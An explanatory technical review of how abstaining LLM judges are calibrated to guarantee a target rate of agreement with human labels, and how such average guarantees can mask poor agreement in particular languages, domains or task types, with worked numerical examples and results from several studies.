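# Agreement guarantees for abstaining AI judges within each domain, language and task type

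## How an abstaining AI judge gets an agreement guarantee

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. Developers use AI judges to fill leaderboards, label training data and supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning, because people cannot read millions of answers. An abstaining judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger judge. With a few hundred human-labelled examples, a user can choose that threshold so that the judge's verdicts agree with human ones at a preset rate, such as 90%. This statistical guarantee does not depend on how good the judge is, but it covers only the average over all the verdicts the judge gives. Guaranteeing agreement within a single language, subject area or type of task requires other methods.

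### Verdicts, confidence and human labels

Most of this research deals with pairwise evaluation, in which the judge reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The human label is the answer that the annotator preferred or, if several annotators rated the pair, usually the answer that most of them preferred.

The central method comes from *Trust or Escalate* (2024) by Jung, Brahman and Choi, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They also measured how much people agree with each other by collecting three to five ratings per pair for a sample of chatbot comparisons. The majority answer drew an average of 90% of the ratings on pairs where the judge gave a verdict and 82% on pairs where it abstained, so the judge tended to abstain where people were more divided. Even a judge that always picked the majority answer would disagree with a single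 rater on about one in ten of the pairs it accepted.

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that comes with each verdict. The simplest way to get it is to use the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. Another is to ask the model to state a number. Jung and colleagues found that both were too high. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat assistants, the gap between confidence and actual agreement averaged about 0.22 for either measure. Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, puts a few of one annotator's past choices into the prompt and records the probabilities the judge then gives to the two answers. It repeats this for up to five annotators and averages the results, so confidence is lower when the simulated annotators disagree. This method reduced the average gap to 0.095.

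An abstaining judge with threshold λ gives its verdict if its confidence is at least λ. A higher λ usually means better agreement and fewer verdicts. The acceptance rate, which papers often call coverage, is the share of cases that get a verdict.

### The calibration procedure

The user names two numbers. The first, α, is the highest tolerated rate of disagreement with the human label, so the target agreement is 1 − α. The second, δ, is the failure probability: the chance that an unlucky set of examples produces a threshold that misses the target. The guarantee then reads

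P(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The outer probability runs over the examples that the user happened to label. Jung and colleagues find λ as follows.

1. Collect a calibration set of human-labelled pairs, run the judge on each pair, and record its verdict and its confidence.
2. Write down a list of thresholds from high to low, for instance starting at 0.999, without looking at the calibration data.
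3. At the first threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the disagreements among them, k.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement at that threshold.
5. If the bound is at most α, move to the next threshold down and count again. If it exceeds α, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Step 4 is needed because the observed disagreement rate k/n can be low by luck. Jung and colleagues use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, which was published in 1934. On each accepted case the judge either disagrees with the human label or does not, so k follows a binomial distribution with n trials and an unknown rate R. The bound is the largest R for which a count of k or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. It equals the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With no disagreements, it reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n).

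Step 5 deals with a different source of luck. When a user tests a hundred thresholds, a bad one, whose true disagreement exceeds α, is more likely to look good by chance than when the user tests only one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, which makes each test much harder to pass. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need this correction. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list. A single valid test passes a bad threshold with probability at most δ, so the probability of ending on a bad threshold is also at most δ, however many thresholds come later.

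The guarantee holds even if agreement does not rise steadily with confidence. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the general framework behind the method, shows that any testing order gives valid error control if the user picks it without looking at the calibration data. When Jung and colleagues introduce fixed-sequence testing, they remark that disagreement tends to increase as the threshold falls. Later papers have read this as a condition for the guarantee, but a badly ordered confidence score only makes the procedure stop early, so the judge abstains more.

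### A worked example

Suppose a user labels 500 pairs and sets both α and δ to 0.10. The counts below are invented, and the bounds are calculated from them using the formula.

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | continue |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | continue |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | continue |
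| 0.80 | 280 | 24 | 8.6% | 11.1% | stop |

The user keeps the threshold at 0.85, where the judge gives a verdict on about 40% of cases. Lowering it to 0.80 would raise that share to 56%, with an observed disagreement rate still under 10% (24 of 280 cases). But a judge with a true disagreement rate of 11% would show 24 or fewer disagreements in 280 cases slightly more than one time in ten, which is a higher risk than the user accepts.

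With these settings, the first threshold must admit at least 22 calibration cases. If only ten reach it, the bound is 21% even when the judge gets all ten right, so the procedure stops immediately and the judge abstains on everything. The judge's confidence scores on a separate batch of unlabelled pairs are enough to find a suitable threshold.

### Results with three older judges

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B-instruct, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. When a judge is not confident enough, the case goes to the next, more expensive one. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that the earlier judges abstained on. Each calibration is allowed a failure probability of δ/3, so the chance that any of the three fails is at most δ. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted mean of the three judges' rates, so it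 cannot exceed the highest of them.

The main experiment used ChatArena, a set of 5,200 comparisons from real conversations with chatbots, each labeled by one annotator. The researchers drew 500 pairs for calibration, tested on other pairs, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.1. The results below are for a target of 85%.

| Method on ChatArena | Acceptance rate | Runs that met the target |
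|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set at 0.85 by hand | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the full procedure | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The last figure is close to the 90% guaranteed by δ = 0.1, which suggests that the procedure is not much stricter than it needs to be. Trusting the observed rate, as in the third row, accepts a similar share of cases but misses the target almost half the time. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts.

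On TL;DR, a set of summaries with several annotators per pair, the cascade met a 90% agreement target in 90.8% of runs and accepted 55.7% of cases. On Auto-J, a smaller benchmark where people could also declare a tie, GPT-4-turbo without abstention agreed with the human label only 63.2% of the time. The cascade met an 80% agreement target there in 90.2% of runs, but it accepted 42.6% of cases.

Simulated Annotators raises API costs. With five simulated annotators per judge, the ChatArena cascade cost nearly three times as much as making one GPT-4-turbo call per case. With one per judge, it cost about a third less than that GPT-4-turbo baseline, and the share of cases it accepted fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

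All three judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger judge should raise the acceptance rates. The guarantee holds for any judge, including a poor one that almost always abstains.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

A second family of methods gives a weaker guarantee but accepts more of the judge's verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an ICML paper, calibrates an abstaining judge so that disagreement is at most α on average over calibration sets. The guarantee has no δ, so it doesn't limit how often an individual calibration set yields a threshold that misses the target.

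The confidence signal deals with position bias, the tendency of judges to favour an answer because it comes first or second. The judge reads each pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities for the same answer. If the judge's preference flips with the order, the average ends up near 50%, which counts as maximal uncertainty.

The threshold rule is a running budget. Each accepted verdict that agrees with the human label contributes −α, and each one that disagrees contributes 1 − α. A threshold is feasible if the sum over the calibration set is −1 or lower, or equivalently if

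disagreements + 1 ≤ α × accepted cases.

The extra 1 allows for the most that a single new case could add. The rule selects the feasible threshold that accepts the most cases. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.80 is feasible because 24 + 1 ≤ 28, so the rule would accept at least 56% of cases, compared with 40% under the first procedure.

Badshah and colleagues evaluated four judges, three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B, on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. They repeated the evaluation over 1,000 random splits, each using half the pairs for calibration. At α = 0.10, average disagreement was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every combination of judge and benchmark. Acceptance ranged from 24.6%, for the smallest judge on MT-Bench, to 98.3%, for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. Qwen2.5-32B had little need to abstain there, because it disagreed with the labels only about 12% of the time before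 any abstention. On Chatbot Arena, the closest match to the data in *Trust or Escalate*, acceptance ranged from 43.0% to 58.3%.

When the average is this close to the limit, many single calibrations can land above it. The third row of the ChatArena table gives a rough idea of how many. The method in that row sets the threshold by the observed rate, which is nearly the same rule without the extra 1, and it met the target in only 54.4% of runs. A team that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months depends on a single calibration set, so the guarantee with a δ is the relevant one. A guarantee on the average is more reasonable for a team that recalibrates every week and cares about the long run.

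The theorem also has a problem. Badshah and colleagues state that average disagreement among accepted verdicts is at most α exactly, but a judge that is wrong 15% of the time at every level of confidence is a counterexample when α = 0.10. In roughly one calibration set in five, its ten most confident cases all happen to be right, which is enough for a feasible threshold. The judge then gives verdicts, and on average 15% of them are wrong. The proof misses this because it treats the chosen threshold as if it depended equally on the calibration cases and the new case, which it does not.

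Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a version with the missing term. For a closely related rule on n calibration cases, agreement is at least

1 − α − 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the furthest the threshold moves, counted in ranks of confidence, when one case drops out of the data. If confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones reasonably well, K is small and the correction hardly matters, which fits the results of Badshah and colleagues. If confidence carries little information, the correction can be large. Under the procedure of *Trust or Escalate*, the judge that is always wrong 15% of the time would get past the first test in at most a fraction δ of calibrations.

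### Extensions from 2026

Later papers have extended the method. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets an uncertain judge search the web and try again under a second threshold. For a Qwen3-8B judge checking factual answers from the NQ-Open benchmark, this raised acceptance from 7% to 82% at a tolerated error of 20%. But the proof covers only a fixed pair of thresholds, and searching for the best pair requires a further correction. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) handles more than two candidate answers by first drawing up a shortlist. With ten candidates and an 81% target, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 64–72% of cases, compared with 50–58% without the shortlist. But the end-to-end guarantee requires that the shortlist miss the human favourite less often as confidence rises.

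The third extension, from Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, replaces hand-made confidence scores with a small neural network that learns to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them. They also reran the original procedure with newer judges, in a cascade from Llama3-8B through Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B. On Chatbot Arena, with an 85% agreement target, the original confidence measure gave 51.8% acceptance and met the target in 90.2% of runs. The learned measure raised acceptance to 56.4% and met the target in 92.7% of runs.

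On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the original measure met the target in only 46.9% of runs and the learned one in 51.6%. Jin and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to confidence that does not rise with agreement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fixed-order argument, under which poor ordering should lower acceptance but leave the success rate near 90%. A mismatch between calibration and test data, or a departure from the testing procedure, seems more likely. Either way, the result is a reason to check a calibrated judge against fresh labels before relying on it.

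### What the guarantee assumes and what it averages over

Every guarantee in this family requires the calibration cases to come from the same distribution as the cases the judge will later evaluate. Jung and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution. *SCOPE* needs only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the calibration and test cases is equally likely. Random splits of one dataset satisfy both conditions by construction, so the success rates above show that the method works when its assumption holds but give little evidence of how often it holds in use.

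Jung and colleagues tested one departure from it. They divided ChatArena so that the calibration pairs and the test pairs contained answers from different chatbots. At the 85% target, the cascade still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, and acceptance fell to 55.4%. This is reassuring for the common situation in which a judge calibrated on known models has to assess a new one. But the questions in both halves came from the same pool of users, so the experiment doesn't support calibrating on English small talk and then judging legal answers in Korean.

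Even when calibration perfectly matches use, the guarantee covers only the overall agreement rate among accepted verdicts. If the cases are divided into groups, such as languages, this rate is the sum of w × a over all groups, where w is a group's share of the accepted verdicts and a is the agreement within that group. The procedure uses only the pooled counts n and k at each threshold. In the worked example, 12 disagreements among 200 accepted cases pass the test whether the disagreements are spread over ten languages or all fall in one.

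## How an average guarantee can hide a failing group

How badly one group can do before an average guarantee fails depends mainly on how many of the accepted verdicts belong to it.

### The weighted average

When groups do not overlap, the overall rate of disagreement R is a weighted average, just as overall agreement is. If w_g is group g's share of the accepted verdicts and R_g is the rate of disagreement among them, then

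R = Σ w_g × R_g.

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so w_g × R_g cannot exceed R. When the guarantee holds, R is at most α, and therefore

R_g ≤ α / w_g.

With α = 0.10, the guarantee limits the judge's average disagreement with people to 10% of accepted verdicts. Disagreement can still reach 20% in a group with half of those verdicts, or 50% in a group with a fifth of them, if the judge never disagrees with people in any other group. In a group with 10% or less of the accepted verdicts, the judge can disagree with people every time while the guarantee holds.

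The weight w_g is group g's share of accepted verdicts, which can differ greatly from its share of all cases. If p_g is the group's share of all cases, c_g the acceptance rate within the group and c the overall acceptance rate, then w_g = p_g × c_g / c. When the judge abstains more often in a group, w_g falls, so the average guarantee constrains that group's accepted verdicts less.

Acceptance rates do differ this much. Badshah and colleagues studied judges that can search the web and calibrated them separately on each set of factual questions. At a tolerated error (α) of 10%, a Qwen3-14B judge accepted 78% of cases from TriviaQA and 5% from NQ-Open. At those rates, if half of the cases came from each set, NQ-Open would supply only 6% of the accepted verdicts. Because 6% is below α, a guarantee on the average could hold even if every accepted NQ-Open verdict were wrong.

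### An example with three languages

Suppose a judge with a 90% agreement target receives 2,000 cases in three languages and gives a verdict on half of them. The counts are hypothetical, but the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) includes work by Fu and Liu (2025), who found that judges assessed the same content inconsistently across languages.

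| Language | Cases | Accepted | Disagreements | Agreement | Lowest agreement a 90% average allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,400 | 800 | 32 | 96% | 87.5% |
| Spanish | 400 | 150 | 18 | 88% | 33.3% |
| Bengali | 200 | 50 | 20 | 60% | 0% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 93% | 90% |

Overall agreement is 93%, which is above the target, but agreement in Bengali is only 60%. A coin flip between two answers would be expected to reach 50%. Even if all 50 Bengali verdicts were wrong, there would be 100 disagreements in 1,000 verdicts, and overall agreement would still be 90%.

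Calibration would not reveal the problem either. Among 200 accepted calibration cases in the same proportions, about ten would be in Bengali, and four of those would be disagreements. The full sample would have 14 disagreements, which gives an upper bound of 9.9% on the disagreement rate at δ = 0.10, so the threshold would pass.

A user might try to protect Bengali by tightening the overall target. If a group makes up 5% of the accepted verdicts, limiting its disagreement rate to 10% would require an α of 0.5%. Certifying that α takes at least 460 accepted calibration cases with no disagreements. No judge can meet this target when each label comes from a single annotator, because individual annotators disagree with the majority about 10% of the time, even on the cases a judge accepts.

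The average also depends on the mix of languages. Suppose the accepted verdicts shift to 55% English, 15% Spanish and 30% Bengali, while the disagreement rate in each language stays the same. Overall disagreement becomes

0.55 × 4% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.30 × 40% = 16%,

so agreement falls from 93% to 84% although the judge is no worse in any language. At the acceptance rates in the table, this is a large change: Bengali would have to grow from 10% to about 47% of the submitted cases. But if Bengali grows only at the expense of English, agreement drops below 90% once Bengali supplies a little over 13% of the accepted verdicts, or about 24% of the cases.

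### Why one threshold treats groups differently

A single threshold sets the same minimum confidence for every group, but the same confidence can mean different rates of agreement from group to group. Each group has a curve that gives the chance of agreement at each level of confidence, and R_g depends on the part of the curve above the threshold. The curve can have two kinds of problem, which need different remedies.

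One is overconfidence, where the curve still rises with confidence but is too low. For example, verdicts with 90% confidence might match the human label 90% of the time in English but perhaps 70% of the time in Bengali. A higher threshold for Bengali alone might then restore the target. Overconfidence is common in judges. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 tended to report 90–100% confidence, but their accuracy was well below that. Overconfidence also varies by language, at least in models that are answering questions rather than judging. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

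The other fault is poor ranking, where the curve is flat or falls. Confidence is then a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong, so raising the threshold removes right and wrong verdicts alike. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Jung and colleagues found that how well a judge's confidence ranks its verdicts varies with the task. When they used the judge's own probability as its confidence, GPT-4-turbo had an AUROC of 0.731 on summaries and 0.642 on answers from chat assistants. Mistral-7B had 0.613 and 0.457, so its confidence on chat answers was slightly worse than chance. Their own confidence measure, Simulated Annotators, raised Mistral-7B to 0.654 and 0.632. Much of the gap between tasks therefore came from the confidence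 measure, which a developer can change.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a newer commercial judge that returns label probabilities without any text. Its AUROC was 0.84 on pairs whose answers had matching styles, but 0.76 on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On long prose without a reference answer, every language model judge tested performed near chance but was still confident. A separate threshold for such a group would mostly make the judge abstain.

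Calibration and ranking can fail independently. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked thirteen judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight English-language domains from mathematics to summarisation. They then adjusted the probabilities using labels from one domain and applied the adjustment in another. For the eight main judges, all small open models, Platt scaling, a common two-parameter adjustment, made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did so in 13%, or 9% when they fitted it on 16 labels from the target domain. None of these adjustments can repair a poor ranking, because they rescale the probabilities without changing the order of the cases. The labels record correctness, not human preference. With 40 items per domain, only the aggregate results are informative.

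Accuracy before abstention doesn't reveal a failing group. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that gives half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. In one domain, these probabilities match how often the answers are correct. In another, the answers rated at 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those rated at 75% are correct 25% of the time. In both domains, half of all answers are correct, but a user who accepts only those rated at 75% gets 75% correct answers in the first domain and 25% in the second. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities in a new domain from unlabelled cases alone. A guarantee for Bengali therefore needs Bengali labels or a strong assumption about how Bengali resembles the other languages.

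### When abstention widens the gap

Abstention often helps the weaker groups least, even though they have the most errors to remove. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied image and text classifiers that abstain when confidence is low. They did not test AI judges, but their theory applies to any model that gives a verdict and a confidence score.

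They work with the margin of a case, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is half the log-odds of the chosen answer, so a probability of 50% gives 0 and a probability of 88% gives 1. With a threshold τ, the model is right on accepted cases with a margin of τ or more, wrong on those with a margin of −τ or less, and abstains in between. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the margin, accuracy among accepted cases is

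A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Raising the threshold τ removes both right and wrong answers, so accuracy rises only if a larger share of the wrong answers is removed than of the right ones. Jones and colleagues study symmetric distributions whose log F is concave below the mean, a property they call left-log-concavity. The normal distribution is one example. They prove that, for these distributions, raising τ steadily increases accuracy if the model is right at least half of the time without abstention, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

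The table below applies the formula to three hypothetical groups. Their margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means.

| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95% | 99.5% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its confident answers are the least accurate. A user who looks only at the average would still see accuracy rise with the confidence threshold if the first group is large enough.

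The middle group improves, but less than the first. To measure such differences, Jones and colleagues compare each model with a "group-agnostic reference", which accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the model but picks them at random across all groups. In the reference, the ratio of wrong to right answers falls by the same factor in every group as it does overall. If the weakest group does worse with the model than in the reference, abstention has favoured the other groups.

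They show that this is the normal outcome for a wide class of distributions. If the margins of the weakest group and of all other cases have log-concave densities that differ only by a shift, the weakest group does not beat the reference at any threshold. In the table, for example, the ratio of wrong to right answers falls by a factor of about 9.5 in the first group and only about 2 in the second.

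For other shapes, they give a condition that the weakest group must meet to match the reference at every threshold, when accuracy is above one half in both parts:

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (1 − A_others) / (1 − A_worst).

Here f(0) is the density of cases at zero margin, where the model's confidence is lowest, and A is accuracy without abstention. If the error rate is 30% in the weakest group and 5% elsewhere, these borderline cases must be at least six times as dense in the weakest group. Their density has to rise in proportion to the error rate, which doesn't happen when the model is overconfident.

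Jones and colleagues tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because models are known to rely on misleading cues there, such as predicting hair colour from gender. Higher thresholds raised average accuracy on all five. Accuracy in the weakest group fell on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where that group tends to be blond men. It rose and fell unevenly on three other datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose steadily, from 65% when the model answered everything to 75% when it answered half of the cases. Over the same range, accuracy in the next weakest group rose from 77% to 95%. On every dataset, the weakest group did worse than in the group-agnostic reference.

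This evidence comes from datasets with strong misleading cues, so it doesn't establish that abstaining judges usually widen gaps. But judges encounter misleading cues too. In the study by Li, Miao and colleagues, an elaborate style made errors harder to detect. Jones and colleagues tested a remedy in which they trained the model to minimise its loss in the worst group. This made accuracy before abstention more equal, and higher thresholds then generally improved the weakest groups as well, with small shortfalls against the reference on two datasets. This method needs group labels during training, and few users of an AI judge can retrain the judge.

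### A measured case from intensive care

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports both a certified average and a group with weaker results. The system is a medical classifier, not a judge, and it decides whether to silence alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Of the 5,037 alarms in the dataset, 71% were false. Silencing an alarm corresponds to accepting a judge's verdict, and silencing a genuine alarm is an error. The certification uses the same exact binomial bound as the procedure for judges, with δ = 0.05 and a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidate policies.

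Patients with only heart traces and no usable pulse signal made up 6% of the evaluations. The results below combine three training runs with different random seeds.

| Tolerated error | No usable pulse signal | All signals present |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 errors in 213 (7.5%) | 180 errors in 6,133 (2.9%) |
| 10% | 53 errors in 453 (11.7%) | 684 errors in 9,777 (7.0%) |

At α = 0.05, cases without a pulse signal made up about 3.4% of the silenced alarms in the table. Because that share is below 5%, every one of these cases could be an error and the average could still meet the limit. Leaving them out would lower the combined error rate only from 3.1% to 2.9%. The overall rate met the limit in every run, but the rate in the small group exceeded 5% in two of the three runs. At the looser setting, the group's rate exceeded 10% in all three. Syed and Yasaei describe the guarantee as "working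 as specified".

The size of the gap is uncertain. The same alarms recur across the three runs, and alarms from one patient record are related, so the 16 errors are not independent. In the worst run, the error rate in the small group was 9.2%, with an interval from 3.8% to 18.1%, which includes the 5% limit. The direction of the gap was the same in all six combinations of run and limit. On a separate test set, the 35 alarms without a pulse signal again had a higher error rate at the 10% limit, but no errors at the 5% limit.

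Among silenced alarms, a larger share was genuine when the pulse signal was missing. This doesn't show that genuine alarms in that group were more likely to be silenced, as a clinician might assume. Checking that would require dividing the number of genuine alarms silenced in the group by all the genuine alarms in the group. Similarly, R_g covers only the verdicts a judge gives in a group, not the cases where it abstains.

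### Telling the failures apart

The guarantee often still holds when agreement in some language is poor. The remedy depends on what caused the poor agreement.

A guarantee is broken if the overall rate of disagreement exceeds α in more than a fraction δ of calibrations, on cases like those in the calibration set. One bad calibration is weak evidence of a broken guarantee, since δ = 0.10 allows one in ten. A pattern of misses suggests a flaw in the procedure, such as setting the threshold by the observed rate instead of the upper bound. That flaw has to be corrected in the procedure itself, because separate thresholds for each group would not help if they were set the same way.

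In the alarm study, by contrast, the overall rate stayed within its limit, but the guarantee never covered the small group. Recalibrating with more data of the same kind would make the average more precise without reducing the group's risk, because protecting the group requires a guarantee that applies to it specifically.

A change in the mix of groups is different again, because the overall rate itself can exceed α although the calibration was correct. If w′ and R′ are the shares and disagreement rates after deployment, the change in overall disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

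R′ − R = Σ (w′_g − w_g) × R_g + Σ w′_g × (R′_g − R_g).

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within groups, such as Bengali users starting to ask harder questions. In the three-language example, the first sum is 9 percentage points and the second is zero. The user can monitor the first sum without new human labels by counting accepted verdicts by language and reusing the disagreement rates from calibration. Estimating the second requires new labels from each group.

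Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that an average guarantee violated the limit for groups in 47% of trials, but the experiment measured a question-answering model's overall error after hard questions rose from a third to half of the test cases. This change in the mix of groups would not have pushed the overall error rate over the limit if every group's rate had been within it, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest rate in it. A guarantee for each group therefore also protects the average against any change in the mix, as long as the disagreement rates within the groups stay the same.

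## How judges' agreement with humans differs by language, domain and task

Measured gaps between groups range from a few percentage points to almost fifty. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found that in ten Indian languages, GPT-4 matched people's choices in 73% of comparisons about health and finance, but 65% of those about local culture. On the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 picked the right answer for 90% of safety prompts and 42% of prompts with a precise formatting rule. Studies report such gaps using several measures, and two common ones can rank the same groups in opposite orders.

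### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two labels match. It is the quantity that an agreement guarantee covers. Some matches happen by luck, and kappa corrects for them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two.

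Suppose that a judge and a person each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect in two languages. The counts are invented.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each rater marks correct | 90 | 50 |
| Both say correct | 83 | 38 |
| Both say incorrect | 3 | 38 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 76% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Raw agreement is higher in language A, but kappa is higher in language B. The judge catches only 3 of the 10 incorrect answers in A, compared with 38 of 50 in B. A judge that called every answer correct would agree with the person 90% of the time in A, so it could meet a 90% target with a kappa of zero.

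Pairwise evaluation largely avoids this problem if the user shuffles the order of the two answers. Each position then wins about half the time, so p_e is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly 2p_o − 1 when there are no ties. A 90% agreement target corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8.

### Consistency across languages

The most widely cited figure on multilingual judges, from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), measures whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages, not whether it agrees with people. Fu and Liu tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B on five datasets, which together cover 25 languages and include question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue.

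Every answer was the dataset's reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct", or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa across the languages. A judge that made the same mistakes in every language would have a kappa of 1.

The paper's abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3. The average over all judges and datasets in its results is lower, at 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent, averaging 0.34 for verdicts and 0.23 for grades.

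These numbers understate how consistent the judges were across languages. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 97.7% of the reference answers on XQuAD, a question-answering set, but its kappa was 0.14. Solving the formula for p_o, the raw agreement, shows that any two languages received the same verdict about 96% of the time on average. The highest kappa in the study, 0.54 for GPT-4o on summaries, corresponds to raw agreement of only about 79%. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) ran a similar test in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* and warn that kappa falls towards zero when almost all scores are high, even if raw agreement is substantial.

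Lopsided labels don't fully explain the low agreement between languages. Llama-3.3-70B accepted only 64% of the reference solutions in the mathematics set, so its verdicts were fairly mixed, yet the Cohen's kappa between its Telugu and English verdicts was 0.002. On XQuAD, by comparison, the kappas between English and Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Asking for an explanation along with the grade raised GPT-4o's kappa on XQuAD slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32.

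### Agreement with native speakers

Watts and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on agreement with people. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages, half about local culture and the rest about health and finance. The researchers collected answers from 30 models. GPT-4-32K and three native speakers then evaluated each case, comparing 21,690 pairs of answers and directly rating 8,640 single answers. Both the people and the judge could declare a tie in the comparisons.

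| Evaluation and question type | Kappa between people | Kappa, judge and people | Raw agreement between people | Raw agreement, judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 73% | 73% |
| Pairwise, culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 67% | 65% |
| Direct, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 | 70% | 65% |
| Direct, culture | 0.47 | 0.24 | 71% | 57% |

In pairwise comparisons, the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. In direct ratings of cultural answers, it agreed with people far less than they agreed with each other, although they agreed about as well on these answers as on health and finance. These results make the judge look slightly better relative to people than it should, because the researchers compared it with the combined human label, which is less noisy than a single person's.

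Agreement between the judge and people also varied by language. It was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi for pairwise comparisons, and in Bengali and Odia for direct ratings. The judge's ratings were much too high. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave five models a perfect average in Bengali, while people gave the same five between 2.05 and 4.35. It gave Gemma 7B, a small open model, 4.25, while people gave it 0.40.

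These differences between languages rest on only 20 questions each, so some may reflect the questions. GPT-4-32K is also several generations old.

Agreement on rankings can be high where agreement on single verdicts is low, because errors on individual comparisons can cancel out over a whole leaderboard. In Marathi, the judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, above the ten-language average of 0.76. An abstaining judge's guarantee concerns individual verdicts, so a good match between leaderboards is weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

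Newer evidence from African languages also suggests that judges agree with humans more in English. Mehrabi and colleagues tested four open models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) with nine versions of the prompt, comparing the judges' scores with human scores for 12,565 translations in 11 African languages. The rank correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, where 1 would mean an identical order. With the best prompt, which tells the judge to act as a professional evaluator, correlations were 0.37–0.42 on these translations. The average was 0.48 when the researchers included two English datasets, but one of these contains summaries, so language is not the only difference.

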